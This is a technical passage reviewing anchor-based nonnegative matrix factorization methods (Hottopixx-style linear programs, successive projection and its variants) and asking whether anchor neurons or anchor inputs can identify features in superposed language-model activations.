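*Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Using Linear Optimization* (Gillis and Luce, 2013) traced the weakness to constraint 3. Its example has r corners and one further point, the average of them all, with no noise in the data. Suppose r = 100 and the analyst allows for noise at level ε anyway. Each corner then needs a weight of only 1 − 2ε, and constraint 3 forces the program to place the remaining 200ε somewhere. If the average point has the lowest cost, all of it goes there. Once ε exceeds 1/202, the average point gets more weight than a corner, and the program mistakes it for one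 even though the data are noiseless.

Their remedy is to drop the constraint. The new program minimizes the weighted sum of the diagonal, with positive costs, and selects every point whose weight comes out above a threshold, which is one half for the usual settings. Nothing forces spare weight onto the wrong points, and in the example the program works for any ε below one half. If the program allows an error of ρε in each row, it recovers the anchors when

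ε ≤ κ(1 − β) min(1, ρ) / (5(ρ + 2)).

The best choice is ρ = 1, which gives a bound of κ(1 − β)/15. The bound no longer depends on the number of factors r, and the analyst no longer needs to know r because the program finds it. Gillis and Luce also proved that for ρ = 1 no analysis of this program could improve the bound by more than a factor of 7.5.

The analyst still has to supply ε. Gillis and Luce point out that some input of this kind is necessary, because a few factors can fit noisy data roughly and more factors can fit them closely, so the analyst has to choose. The program in *Refinement of Hottopixx Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Under Noisy Separability* (Mizutani, 2021) instead keeps the total weight at r and minimizes the error of the recipes, so it needs r but not ε. Its guarantee is the same as Gillis's, except that r + 1 is back in the denominator.

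The next table compares how much noise each guarantee tolerates. The third row is the 2011 method of Arora and colleagues, which tolerates ε up to α²/(20 + 13α). The last row is α/2, which Gillis proved is a limit for every method, because noise of that size can push a corner into the hull of the others. The entries marked "at least" use Gillis's inequalities relating the two sets of measures, κ ≥ α/2 and 1 − β ≥ d₀/2.

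| Method | Six words, r = 3 | r = 100, α = d₀ = 0.5 | r = 4,096, α = d₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 0.0019 | 0.00028 | 0.000027 |
| Program without constraint 3, ρ = 1 | 0.0061 | at least 0.0042 | at least 0.017 |
| Separate test for each point | 0.0084 | 0.0094 | 0.030 |
| Limit for any method | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The oldest method tolerates the most noise in every column, and it needs no margin d₀. But its factorization is less accurate, with an error that can reach 10ε/α + 7ε, or 27ε for α = 0.5, while the original program guarantees an error of at most 2ε. The oldest method also needs α as an input, and as Bittorf and colleagues remark, nobody can estimate α without knowing which points are anchors.

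### Copies and outliers

All the bounds for the single program shrink to zero as non-anchor points approach the anchors, because d₀ goes to 0 and β to 1. Gillis calls the margin a very unnatural condition. In a collection of documents, it would require each topic to have exactly one anchor word and no other word close to being one.

The program may divide an anchor's unit of weight among several near-copies, so that none has a large share. Gillis therefore added a second step that groups nearby points, adds up their weights and picks one representative from each heavy group. This works without any margin if ε < ωκ/(99(r + 1)), where ω is the smallest distance between two hidden rows. The recovered rows are then within 49(r + 1)ε/κ + 2ε of the true ones. For r = 4,096, even the largest possible values, κ = 1 and ω = 2, give a tolerance of only 5 × 10⁻⁶. Gillis and Luce proved the same bound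 for their own program with this step added. They believe that the dependence on r is an artefact of the proof, but have not proved this.

Near-copies of an anchor can also be useful, since averaging them cancels some of their noise. Pan and colleagues built a convex program around this idea. It minimizes the sum of the squared diagonal entries, which is smallest when an anchor's weight is spread evenly over its copies. Four copies with weight 1/4 each give a sum of 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, whereas a single copy with weight 1 gives a sum of 1. The solution therefore identifies the whole group of copies, which the analyst can average, as well as the number of factors and the number of copies for each. With earlier methods of this kind, the analyst had to know the group size in advance.

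An outlier is a harder case, because a point that no mixture of the others can reproduce is a corner by definition. The off-diagonal entries help because an anchor appears in the recipes of many other points, while an outlier appears only in its own. Gillis and Luce accept a point only if its weights in the recipes of other points add up to at least one half. Their guarantee for this test is weak, because the noise it tolerates is inversely proportional to the number of data points. Solving for the recipes again with only the selected corners makes the tolerance inversely proportional to the number of anchors and outliers instead.

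### Greedy methods and the rank condition

Most practitioners use something faster. The successive projection algorithm picks one corner at a time:

1. Select the data point with the greatest Euclidean length.
2. Subtract from every point its component along the selected one, so that the selected point becomes zero.
3. Repeat with what is left until r points have been selected.

The first step always selects a corner, because a weighted average is never longer than the longest point in it. The second step preserves mixtures, so a point that was half A and half B is still half of what remains of A and half of what remains of B. On the six words, the algorithm first selects "dividend", with length 0.81. After the subtraction, "soccer" is the longest at 0.54, just ahead of "win" at 0.50. It selects "senator" third, after which every remaining point is zero.

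The method tolerates noise, but not much if the hidden factors are close to linearly dependent. Let σ be the smallest singular value of the matrix of the r factors, which is zero exactly when they are dependent, and let q be the length of the longest factor divided by σ. If every point has an error of Euclidean length at most ε, and ε is below a constant times σ/(√r q²), the algorithm finds every factor to within a constant times εq². Barbarino and Gillis (2024), in *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm*, proved that the q² in the error is unavoidable for three or more factors.

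Several refinements change the data before the selection starts. Gillis and Vavasis (2013), in *Semidefinite Programming Based Preconditioning for More Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, fit the smallest origin-centered ellipsoid that contains the data, then stretch the space to turn the ellipsoid into a sphere. With exact data, this makes the factors orthogonal. With noisy data, it raises the tolerance to a constant times σ/(r√r), a bound that does not include q. Jin, Moryoussef and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Algorithm and Bounds for Successive Projection*, instead project the data and remove some of the noise, because plain successive projection does poorly with strong noise or outliers.

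All of these need the factors to be independent, or nearly so. The linear program needs only that they be simplicial, which is a much weaker requirement when factors outnumber dimensions. For example, a toy network of Elhage and colleagues stored four features along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Suppose that the strengths on each input sum to one and that each feature has an anchor input. The data then fill a square whose corners are the four directions. Successive projection might select (1, 0) first. It then subtracts each point's component along that direction, which reduces both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to zero and leaves the remaining data on the vertical axis. Selecting (0, 1) next reduces everything to zero, so the algorithm finds only two of the four features. In general, it cannot find more features than the data have dimensions.

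Arora and colleagues later proposed a variant that begins by moving the first selected point to the origin instead of projecting it away. This variant finds one more corner, for a total of three of the four corners. It suffices whenever the factors are affinely independent, meaning that none lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. The three directions 120° apart in Shi and colleagues' example meet this condition, but the corners of a square do not.

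Gillis (2013), in *Successive Nonnegative Projection Algorithm for Robust Nonnegative Blind Source Separation*, went further by changing the subtraction. Ordinary projection may subtract a negative amount of a selected point, which is how (−1, 0) disappeared. His successive non-negative projection algorithm instead subtracts from each data point the nearest point in the convex hull of the origin and the points selected so far. For (−1, 0), the nearest point on the segment from the origin to (1, 0) is the origin, so (−1, 0) stays unchanged and the algorithm goes on to find all four corners.

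It does not cover every simplicial set of factors, though. Gillis gives the example of (4, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1), the corners of a triangle. The algorithm selects (4, 0) first, then subtracts from each of the other corners the nearest point on the segment from the origin to (4, 0). These points are (1, 0) and (3, 0), so both corners leave the remainder (0, 1). Every point on the line between the two corners leaves the same remainder, so the algorithm may select one of these mixtures as its next corner. His guarantee therefore requires the other factors to have distinct, non-zero remainders, whichever factors the algorithm has already removed. Linearly independent factors always satisfy this, and so do most triangles in the plane.

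| Method | Condition on the hidden factors | Input needed | Corners found in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original linear program | simplicial | r and ε | 4 |
| Linear program without constraint 3 | simplicial | ε | 4 |
| Successive projection | linearly independent | r | 2 |
| Successive projection with a shift | affinely independent | r | 3 |
| Successive non-negative projection | simplicial, with distinct remainders | r | 4 |

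The simplicial condition is enough for the linear programs only if the weights in each recipe sum to one. This follows from the existing constraints for normalized non-negative data, but for other data it must be added as a constraint. Gillis notes in his 2012 analysis that adding it keeps the program linear. Pan and colleagues stress that only the weights need to be non-negative, so the dictionary can have negative entries. But if the strengths on an input can add up to any total, the sum-to-one constraint is wrong, and each factor must lie outside the cone of the others. The square passes this stricter test, but the triangle fails it because (3, 1) is a positive combination of (4, 0) and (1, 1).

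### Cost

The linear program has one variable for each pair of data points, so six words need 36 variables. In a language model, the data points are activation vectors, and a million of them need 10¹² variables. A million is a small sample compared with the 8 billion on which Bricken and colleagues trained. Nguyen, Fu and Wu (2021), in *Memory-Efficient Convex Optimization for Self-Dictionary Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, calculate that storing C for 100,000 points takes 74.5 gigabytes, so storing it for a million would take about 7.5 terabytes.

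General-purpose software becomes impractical at much smaller sizes. In 2013, Gillis and Luce needed about a minute on a two-core machine for 100 points in 100 dimensions. Bittorf and colleagues wrote their own solver, which makes small corrections to C using one randomly chosen column of the data at a time. With it, they factored a matrix with 100,000 rows and a million columns in a few minutes on a multicore workstation. The rows were the data points, so C had 10¹⁰ entries.

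Nguyen and colleagues avoid storing all of C. Their algorithm starts with empty recipes and at each step moves every recipe slightly toward a single data point. If that point is always an anchor, each recipe has at most r non-zero entries, and memory grows in proportion to N instead of N². They prove that this happens if the noise is suitably limited, but their theorems assume linearly independent factors, so the memory saving is guaranteed only where successive projection would also work.

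Other work, from hyperspectral imaging, keeps the original guarantee and shrinks the problem. Each pixel in a hyperspectral image records light at many wavelengths, and an anchor is a pixel that shows a single material. Mizutani (2024), in *Endmember Extraction from Hyperspectral Images Using Self-Dictionary Approach with Linear Programming*, solves the program on a subset of the variables and adds others as needed. A standard test image of about 100,000 pixels still takes 8 hours, compared with a few seconds for successive projection. Mizutani (2025), in *Hyperspectral Image Data Reduction for Endmember Extraction*, first discards every pixel that lies inside the cone of the others, since such a pixel must be a mixture. This leaves 483 pixels of the test image. He proves that if the noise is small enough, some of the remaining pixels are still close to the pure materials. The program alone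 is less accurate on so few pixels, so he adds back random samples of the discarded ones, repeats the calculation several times and averages the results. The procedure takes 16 minutes and is about as accurate as the 8-hour version.

The set of activations is unlikely to shrink as much. In an image with a few materials, most pixels lie well inside the cone, but in thousands of dimensions a little noise is enough to put most points outside the cone of the others. Taking a random sample of the activations requires even less computation, but the sample may leave out the anchors, and then, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, any method of this kind will fail. Successive projection could handle the full million activations. For the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma-2-9B, it would need about 2.6 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations to select 3,584 directions, which would take a modern graphics processor seconds.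 It would then have to stop, having selected fewer than 3% of the directions needed for a dictionary of 131,072 features.

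## Anchor neurons and anchor inputs

An anchor word is a row of D with one non-zero entry. For activations X ≈ DZ, the anchor assumption can apply to either D or Z. An anchor neuron is a coordinate of the activation vector to which only one feature contributes, so its row of D has one non-zero entry. An anchor input activates only one feature, so its column of Z has one non-zero entry.

The analyst can read a feature's strengths from an anchor neuron and its direction from an anchor input. In the earlier example with three inputs, feature A points along (1, 0) and feature B along (1, 1). Only B contributes to the second neuron, so it is an anchor for B, and its values on the three inputs (1, 1 and 2) are B's strengths. A has no anchor neuron, because B also contributes to the first neuron. The example has no anchor inputs, because both features are active on all three inputs. If a fourth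 input activated A alone with strength 5, its activation vector would be (5, 0), which is A's direction up to scale.

Anchor neurons have a precedent in the anchor words of topic models, and anchor inputs have precedents in the pure pixels of hyperspectral imaging and in documents about a single topic. The earliest provable topic methods, which *A provable SVD-based algorithm for learning topics in dominant admixture corpus* (2014) reviews, required every document to have a single topic. This is a much stronger requirement than one anchor input per feature.

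### Why superposition rules out a full set of anchor neurons

Suppose each of the m features has an anchor neuron. As with anchor words, the anchor rows form an m × m diagonal block inside D, so the feature directions are linearly independent. D therefore has rank m, so m ≤ d and DᵀD is invertible. Elhage and colleagues define this condition as the absence of superposition. The proof does not use non-negativity, so it also covers directions with negative entries.

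When m exceeds d, the same result follows from counting, because features that outnumber neurons cannot each have a neuron of their own. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) make this pigeonhole argument in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. The rank proof also covers layers with at least as many neurons as features. For example, three features whose directions lie in one plane cannot all have anchor neurons, even in a layer of 1,000 neurons. But the result depends on the definition of superposition. Under Prieto and colleagues' looser definition, some dictionaries in superposition can have a full set of anchors, as the non-orthogonal topics in the earlier example did.

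A few features might still have anchor neurons under superposition, but no other feature can use an anchor neuron, so the remaining features would have to share fewer dimensions. The dictionary for Gemma-2-9B, for example, has 131,072 features in 3,584 dimensions, or about 37 per dimension. If half of the coordinates were anchors for different features, the remaining 129,280 features would have to share 1,792 coordinates, or about 72 per dimension. If every set of d feature directions is linearly independent, as is almost surely true of randomly chosen directions, no feature can have an anchor neuron. All the other directions would need a zero in that coordinate, which would confine them to d − 1 dimensions, but there are at least d of them, so they span the whole space.

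A layer can also lack anchor neurons without superposition, as in the earlier example of two orthogonal features at 45° to the neuron axes. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) treats this as the expected outcome wherever nothing in the network favors the neuron axes. Features can share neurons even in layers that do favor the axes. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others in which random initialization assigns several features to one neuron, and regularization or noise keeps them there, even though the layer has enough neurons for all of them. A lack of anchor neurons is therefore weak evidence of superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

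A feature can occupy a single neuron without that neuron being an anchor. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives a hypothetical example of 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Each of the 200 features occupies a single neuron, so every column of D has one non-zero entry. But every row has two, so none of the neurons is an anchor. Conversely, "soccer" was an anchor for sports even though sports also used the words "win" and "year".

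### Changing the coordinates

The analyst might look for anchors in a different coordinate system. Multiplying every activation vector by an invertible d × d matrix B gives BX = (BD)Z, which changes the dictionary but not the code. If the feature directions are linearly independent, some B makes m of the coordinates anchors, one for each feature. For the two features at 45°, a rotation back onto the axes does this. If the directions are dependent, no B gives a full set of anchors, because BD has the same rank as D. So a full set exists in some coordinate system exactly when there is no superposition.

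The choice of coordinates is often arbitrary anyway. Researchers commonly train SAEs on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Elhage and colleagues give it as an example of a space without a privileged basis. Applying a matrix M to this vector and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow produces an identical model with different coordinates. An anchor neuron in the residual stream would therefore exist only because of an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Anchor inputs do not have this problem, because Z is the same in every coordinate system.

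Another idea is to convert activations into scores for the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's vocabulary. A language model multiplies its final activation vector by an unembedding matrix U, which has one row per token, to get logits, the scores it converts into probabilities for the next token. Multiplying the feature dictionary D by U gives a new dictionary, UD, with a row for every token and a column for every feature, like the words × topics matrix of a topic model. Since tokens usually far outnumber dimensions, it might seem that every feature could have a token that it alone affects.

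But the extra rows do not raise the rank of UD above d. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) proves that the logits lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions, however large the vocabulary. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes the same limit, known as the softmax bottleneck, for the logits of any collection of inputs. UD therefore cannot contain anchors for more than d features.

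In the earlier example with A = (1, 0), B = (1, 1) and C = (0, 1), B has no anchor in any vocabulary. Since B = A + C, B's effect on any token's logit is the sum of the effects of A and C. If neither A nor C affects a token's logit, B can't affect it either.

Converting the logits into probabilities does not help. The conversion is nonlinear, so the features' contributions no longer add up, and taking logarithms to restore the sum leads back to a d-dimensional space, apart from a constant for each input. The analyst could instead use the log-probabilities of whole continuations. These are not a linear function of a single activation vector, so the rank proof for the softmax bottleneck does not cover them. But *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) finds empirically that a table of these log-probabilities across many prompts and continuations is also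 approximately low-rank.

A nonlinear readout, such as an SAE's encoder, can avoid the bound. The encoder turns d coordinates into m hidden units, each of which ideally responds to one feature, so these units in effect act as the missing anchor coordinates. But they cannot help identify the features, because training has to find the features before the units can respond to them.

### Anchor inputs remain possible

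The rank proof restricts the rows of D and does not mention the columns of Z. Anchor inputs are therefore possible for any number of features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate superposition with three colors in two dimensions, whose directions are 120° apart:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

Neither neuron is an anchor. But a pure red input has the activation vector (1, 0), a pure green one has (−0.5, 0.87) and a pure blue one has (−0.5, −0.87). If the data include all three, the whole dictionary appears among the activation vectors. This holds for any dictionary, because an input that activates only one feature produces a scaled copy of that feature's direction.

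A full set of anchor inputs puts an m × m diagonal block inside Z. This forces Z to have at least m columns, so the analyst needs at least as many inputs as features. The network's architecture fixes the number of neurons, but the analyst can always collect more inputs.

Still, having the anchors in the data is not enough for uniqueness. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) states that the theorem for anchor words also requires the rank of Z to equal the number of topics. The version for anchor inputs exchanges the roles of D and Z, so it requires D to have rank m, a condition that superposition violates.

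In the color example, Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a dark red, with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) for red, green and blue, has the same activation vector as a salmon color with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3). An anchor input can therefore be indistinguishable from a mixture. If at most two colors can be active at once, the activation vector determines the strengths uniquely, so the value of anchor inputs depends on what else the analyst can assume about the code and the geometry of the directions.

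### Negative activations

Because activations and feature directions can have negative entries, researchers usually replace NMF with semi-non-negative factorization, which requires only the code to be non-negative. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) applies it to models that process both images and text, and adds a penalty that keeps the code sparse.

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies it to the neurons of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. The algorithm alternates between updating D and Z, keeping Z non-negative and retaining only the largest entries in each column of D. More than three quarters of the features matched text about their concept better than neutral text, and the features steered the models' output better than SAE features did. However, the experiments used only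 100 to 400 features for layers with thousands of neurons, so they did not test an overcomplete dictionary.

Shafran and colleagues also found that features for the days of the week share a core group of neurons and differ in a few exclusive ones. These exclusive neurons distinguish one day from another, but they would be anchors only if no other feature in the layer used them.

Negative entries in D cause more trouble for anchor neurons than for anchor inputs. The corner argument for anchor words requires every other word's row to be a non-negative combination of anchor rows. With negative entries in D, this fails even without superposition. For example, a neuron with weight 1 on feature A and −1 on feature B has a row equal to A's strengths minus B's. This row can lie outside the cone of the two anchor rows, and then the extreme rows no longer show which neurons are anchors.

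For anchor inputs, the weights in the combination come from Z, which is still non-negative, so every activation vector lies in the cone of the anchor inputs, whatever the signs in D. Only the normalization has to change, because the entries of an activation vector can sum to zero or less.

### Anchors in nonlinear models

Statisticians have another way to find anchor neurons. It uses covariances instead of corners, so it tolerates negative entries. In factor analysis, each observed variable is a weighted sum of hidden factors plus noise, and a pure variable is one that depends on a single factor. *Adaptive Estimation in Structured Factor Models with Applications to Overlapping Clustering* (2017) assumes at least two pure variables per factor. *Inference in latent factor regression with clusterable features* (2019) explicitly allows weights of either sign, and in *funFMC* (2026) a pure variable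 equals plus or minus its factor, up to noise.

Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) extend the idea to nonlinear models in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*. They use "feature" for an observed dimension of the data, so their "anchor feature" corresponds to an anchor neuron here. In their model, a mask for each observed dimension selects a few of the hidden factors, and a neural network turns them into the observed value.

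A small linear case shows how the covariance test works. Suppose that sports and politics are hidden factors with variance 1 and correlation 0.6. "Soccer" and "striker" each equal the sports factor plus noise, "senator" and "ballot" each equal the politics factor plus noise, and "win" is 0.5 times sports plus 0.4 times politics plus noise. The covariances between different words are:

| | soccer | striker | senator | ballot | win |
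|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soccer | – | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| striker | 1 | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| senator | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 1 | 0.7 |
| ballot | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | – | 0.7 |
| win | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.7 | 0.7 | – |

The two anchors for each factor have their largest covariance with each other. "Win" has its largest covariance with the two sports words, but they have theirs with each other, so "win" is not an anchor. A word's variance includes its own noise, so the table leaves out the diagonal and the test needs two anchors per factor.

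The test assumes that both anchors for a factor depend on it in the same way and that the factors are not too closely related. Moran and colleagues note that if every article about sports also discussed politics, and vice versa, "soccer" would covary as strongly with "senator" as with "striker". The test also assumes that shared words do not respond too strongly. If "win" had a weight of 1 on both topics, its covariance with "soccer" would be 1.6, and "soccer" and "striker" would no longer match.

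Moran and Krishnan (2026), in *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis*, replace this test with one that compares whole rows of the correlation matrix. Two dimensions are anchors for the same factor if their rows are proportional, ignoring the diagonal. In the example, covariances give the same answer, and "soccer" and "striker" have identical covariances with the other three words. "Soccer" has covariances of 1, 0.6 and 0.6 with "striker", "senator" and "ballot", while the strong version of "win" has 1.6 with all three, so their rows are not proportional and the test still works. The two anchors for a factor now need to match only up to a constant multiple, but each must rise or fall steadily with its factor.

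Moran and Krishnan prove that, under these and some further conditions, the data determine the number of factors and which factors affect each dimension. The data also determine the distribution of the factors, up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. With data from several studies, the method can distinguish shared factors from those specific to one study. Moran and Krishnan apply it to gene expression in the blood platelets of 1,463 healthy donors and patients with various diseases.

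Neither method runs its test in practice. Both fit the model with a prior that favors sparse masks, which Moran and Krishnan found works better than fixing the anchors directly. Moran and colleagues simulated data with seven observed dimensions and two factors. The model started with five factors and correctly eliminated three.

These anchors belong to the neuron side because the mask of an observed dimension is the same for every data point. If every factor needs two dimensions of its own, there can be at most half as many factors as dimensions, so requiring these anchors rules out superposition even though the model is nonlinear. A layer with 3,584 coordinates could have no more than 1,792 features.

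### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, connect the two fields more directly. They model an embedding, a vector that represents a text or an image, as the sum of many small contributions. Each contribution comes from one topic, drawn according to the document's mixture of topics, and adds that topic's direction with a random strength. Let a be the list of total strengths of the topics. Girrbach and Akata assume that the topic directions do not vary, that the strengths of different topics are independent given the mixture, that all mixtures are equally likely beforehand, and that the overall strength follows an exponential distribution. The most probable a for an embedding x then minimizes

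‖x − Da‖² / (2σ²) + β Σ_k a_k, with every a_k ≥ 0,

where σ² is the variance of the noise and β is the rate of the exponential distribution. This is the standard SAE objective.

The derivation preserves a topic model's additive structure and non-negative weights, but the topics become directions, which can have negative entries, instead of probability distributions over a vocabulary. The model contains no words, so it has no rows that could be anchor words. Girrbach and Akata explain why the SAE objective is a reasonable way to estimate a topic model, but they don't prove that the dictionary is unique, so a different one might fit the same data equally well.

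Girrbach and Akata freeze the trained SAE and then learn a distribution over words for each feature, choosing the distributions that best predict each document's words from its feature strengths. In their experiments on text, the SAE had 3,072 features for 768 dimensions, and the vocabulary had 5,000 words. Every feature could have an anchor word, because the strengths come from the nonlinear encoder and the rank bound does not apply. But the dictionary is already fixed when the words are attached, so the anchor words could not help determine it.

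The words do make the features easier to interpret. After merging the features into 50 topics, Girrbach and Akata asked a language model to spot a word that did not belong among five of a topic's top words. It succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 45% for topics from the best competing method. This test measures how coherent the topics are, so a mixture of two related features could also score well.

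## What anchor inputs guarantee when there are more features than dimensions

If every feature has an anchor input, every feature's direction appears among the activation vectors, even when the features outnumber the dimensions. To recover the dictionary, the analyst has to tell the single-feature inputs apart from all the others. The code consists of the feature strengths on every input, including inputs with several active features, and some data determine the dictionary without determining these strengths.

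The pentagon that a toy network of Elhage and colleagues learned is small enough to work through by hand. Its five features are unit vectors in the plane, 72° apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (0.31, 0.95)
- feature 3: (−0.81, 0.59)
- feature 4: (−0.81, −0.59)
- feature 5: (0.31, −0.95)

Neighboring features have a cosine of 0.31, and all other pairs have a cosine of −0.81. Whether a search for corners finds these directions depends on which strengths can occur together:

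| Strengths that occur | Region the data fill | Result of a search for corners or extreme rays |
|---|---|---|
| Any non-negative strengths | the whole plane | nothing |
| Strengths that sum to at most one | a pentagon of radius 1 | the five features |
| Up to two features, each with strength up to one | a pentagon of radius 1.62, turned by 36° | five mixtures |

The pentagon calculations and the numerical estimates for larger dictionaries below are original derivations. The general theorems come from the works named beside them.

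### Strengths without an upper limit

If strengths can take any non-negative value, the data fill the cone of the feature directions. An anchor input can then be distinguished from other inputs only if it lies on an extreme ray of that cone. The pentagon's cone has no extreme rays because its directions positively span the plane, which means that every vector in the plane is a non-negative combination of them. Even a feature's own direction is a combination of others. For example, features 2 and 5, each with strength 1.62, add up to (1, 0), which is also the activation of feature 1 alone with strength 1.

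The dictionary is therefore not identifiable, and neither is the number of features. Any three activation vectors that positively span the plane can serve as the anchor inputs of a different dictionary, which reproduces all the data exactly with three features instead of five.

A set of directions in general position (no d of them linearly dependent) either positively spans the space or fits strictly inside a half-space. In the second case the cone is pointed, like a wedge, and has extreme rays. Wendel's theorem from 1962 gives the probability of this for m independent random directions in d dimensions, provided that each direction is as likely as its opposite:

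P(d, m) = 2^(1−m) Σ_{j<d} C(m−1, j),

where C(m−1, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m − 1. For d = 2 and m = 5, this is (1 + 4)/16 = 5/16.

*Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (2026) proves the formula by reversing the signs of fixed vectors, and in the plane this argument needs no algebra. Given five lines through the origin, there are 32 ways to choose one direction on each. The five directions fit in a half-plane if some arrow makes an angle of less than 90° with all of them. As an arrow turns through a full circle, the set of directions on its side changes ten times, twice for each line. Exactly 10 of the 32 choices therefore fit in a half-plane, wherever the lines are, and the other 22, which include the regular pentagon, do not.

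*Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) writes the same formula as the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in m − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This form shows how abruptly the probability falls. At m = 2d it is exactly one half, and beyond that point the analyst would need an increasingly improbable shortage of heads. For d = 768:

| Number of features | Probability that the cone is pointed |
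|---|---|
| 1,400 | 0.9999 |
| 1,536 | 0.5 |
| 1,700 | 0.00003 |
| 4,096 | less than 10⁻³⁷⁰ |

A pointed cone is necessary but not sufficient, because a feature can also lie inside the cone of the others. In the plane, a pointed cone has only two extreme rays, so at least three of any five features are lost. In high dimensions, a cone can have many more extreme rays. A random direction is an extreme ray with probability P(d − 1, m − 1), which is above 0.999 for 1,400 features in 768 dimensions. *Random cones in high dimensions I* (2020) describes stronger results, in which every group of k directions spans a face with high probability, as long as k grows slowly enough with d. For random directions, anchor inputs therefore still work under moderate superposition, up to nearly two features per dimension, without any limit on the strengths. Dictionaries for language models usually far exceed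 that ratio.

Wendel's formula can be badly wrong for trained features, because they are not random. The clearest exception is a layer whose activations are never negative, such as the output of a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. Anchor inputs are themselves activations, so if there is no constant offset, every feature direction in such a layer has only non-negative coordinates. The directions then all lie in the same orthant, and the cone is pointed however many features there are.

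Directions with nonnegative coordinates also tend to be extreme rays. In a simulation, Gillis drew 20 directions in 10 dimensions with coordinates between 0 and 1, and rejected a draw if the distance from any direction to the cone of the others was at most 1% of that direction's length. He very rarely rejected one. If the coordinates had been symmetric around zero, the cone of the 20 directions would have filled the whole space in half of all draws. The residual stream has coordinates of both signs, so it lacks this protection.

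### Strengths that sum to at most one

If the strengths on each input sum to at most one, the data fill the convex hull of the feature directions and the origin. Distinct unit vectors are always corners of this hull. Different unit vectors partly cancel when averaged, so their average has length less than 1, and no mixture can reproduce a feature at full strength. This holds for any number of features in any number of dimensions greater than one.

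As with the linear programs, the amount of noise that can be tolerated depends on how far each feature lies from the hull of the others, but the hull now also includes the origin.

For feature 1 of the pentagon, the nearest point of that hull is (0.31, 0), halfway between features 2 and 5, so the distance is 0.69. Five orthogonal features in five dimensions would each have a distance of 1, so putting five features in two dimensions reduces the margin by less than a third.

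A similar bound holds for every dictionary of unit vectors. Let c be the largest cosine between two different features, or zero if all the cosines are negative. Feature i has an inner product of 1 with itself and at most c with any combination of the other features whose nonnegative weights sum to at most one, so it lies at least 1 − c away from every such combination. If no cosine exceeds 0.1, the margin is at least 0.9, however many features the dictionary contains. Non-orthogonality alone therefore does little harm to corner-finding. The linear programs tolerate more noise as this margin grows, and they can use the data once the analyst adds the origin as an extra point.

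Gillis tested this setting with his 20 random directions in 10 dimensions. One dataset contained 40 single-feature inputs, two for each feature, and 200 random mixtures of all 20 features. Ordinary successive projection can't find more features than there are dimensions, so it never found more than 10. His non-negative version found all 20 when the noise in each coordinate had a standard deviation of at most 0.017, and 95% of them up to 0.089. In a second dataset, every mixture was the midpoint of two features, and the noise pushed the mixtures outward but left the anchor inputs unchanged. The non-negative version again found all 20 up to a noise level of 0.023. XRAY, a method that looks for extreme rays of the cone instead of corners of the hull, found all 20 only up to 0.001.

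An anchor input also has to reach full strength. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone only at strength 0.5, but also occurs with feature 2, at strength 0.5 each. That mixture has a length of 0.81, compared with 0.5 for the anchor input, and can become a corner in place of the anchor input. A pure pixel is automatically at full strength because its material shares add up to one, but feature strengths in a neural network have no fixed total.

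### Many features at full strength

When each strength ranges independently from zero to one and at most two features are active at a time, the farthest activations are sums of two neighboring features, such as features 1 and 2. Each sum has length 1.62 and points halfway between its two features. These five sums are the corners of the data's convex hull. In the direction of feature 1, the edge of the hull is 1.31 from the origin, so the anchor input with only feature 1 active, at distance 1, lies inside. The same is true of the other features' anchor inputs.

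A corner search returns five candidate features, the expected number, but each is a mixture of true features. The fit doesn't reveal this, because the mixtures reproduce all the data exactly, using non-negative weights that sum to at most one. For example, feature 1 alone is 0.38 times the sum of features 1 and 2, plus 0.38 times the sum of features 1 and 5. An anchor input for feature 1 would become a corner only if its strength exceeded 1.31.

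The same number measures interference. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) uses the pentagon to show that when features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, projecting the activation onto feature 1 gives 1.31 instead of 1. This interference also pushes the edge of the data past the anchor input.

This failure occurs only under superposition. If any two features can be active together at full strength, the anchor input for feature i (also at full strength) is a corner only if some direction has a positive inner product with feature i and a negative one with every other feature. Such a direction always exists when the features are linearly independent. Sums of several features are then corners too, so a corner search finds too many candidates, but the anchor inputs are among them. If the feature directions are random, reversing all of them except feature i's does not change the probabilities,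 so such a direction exists with Wendel's probability P(d, m). Anchor inputs are therefore almost never corners once m is well above 2d.

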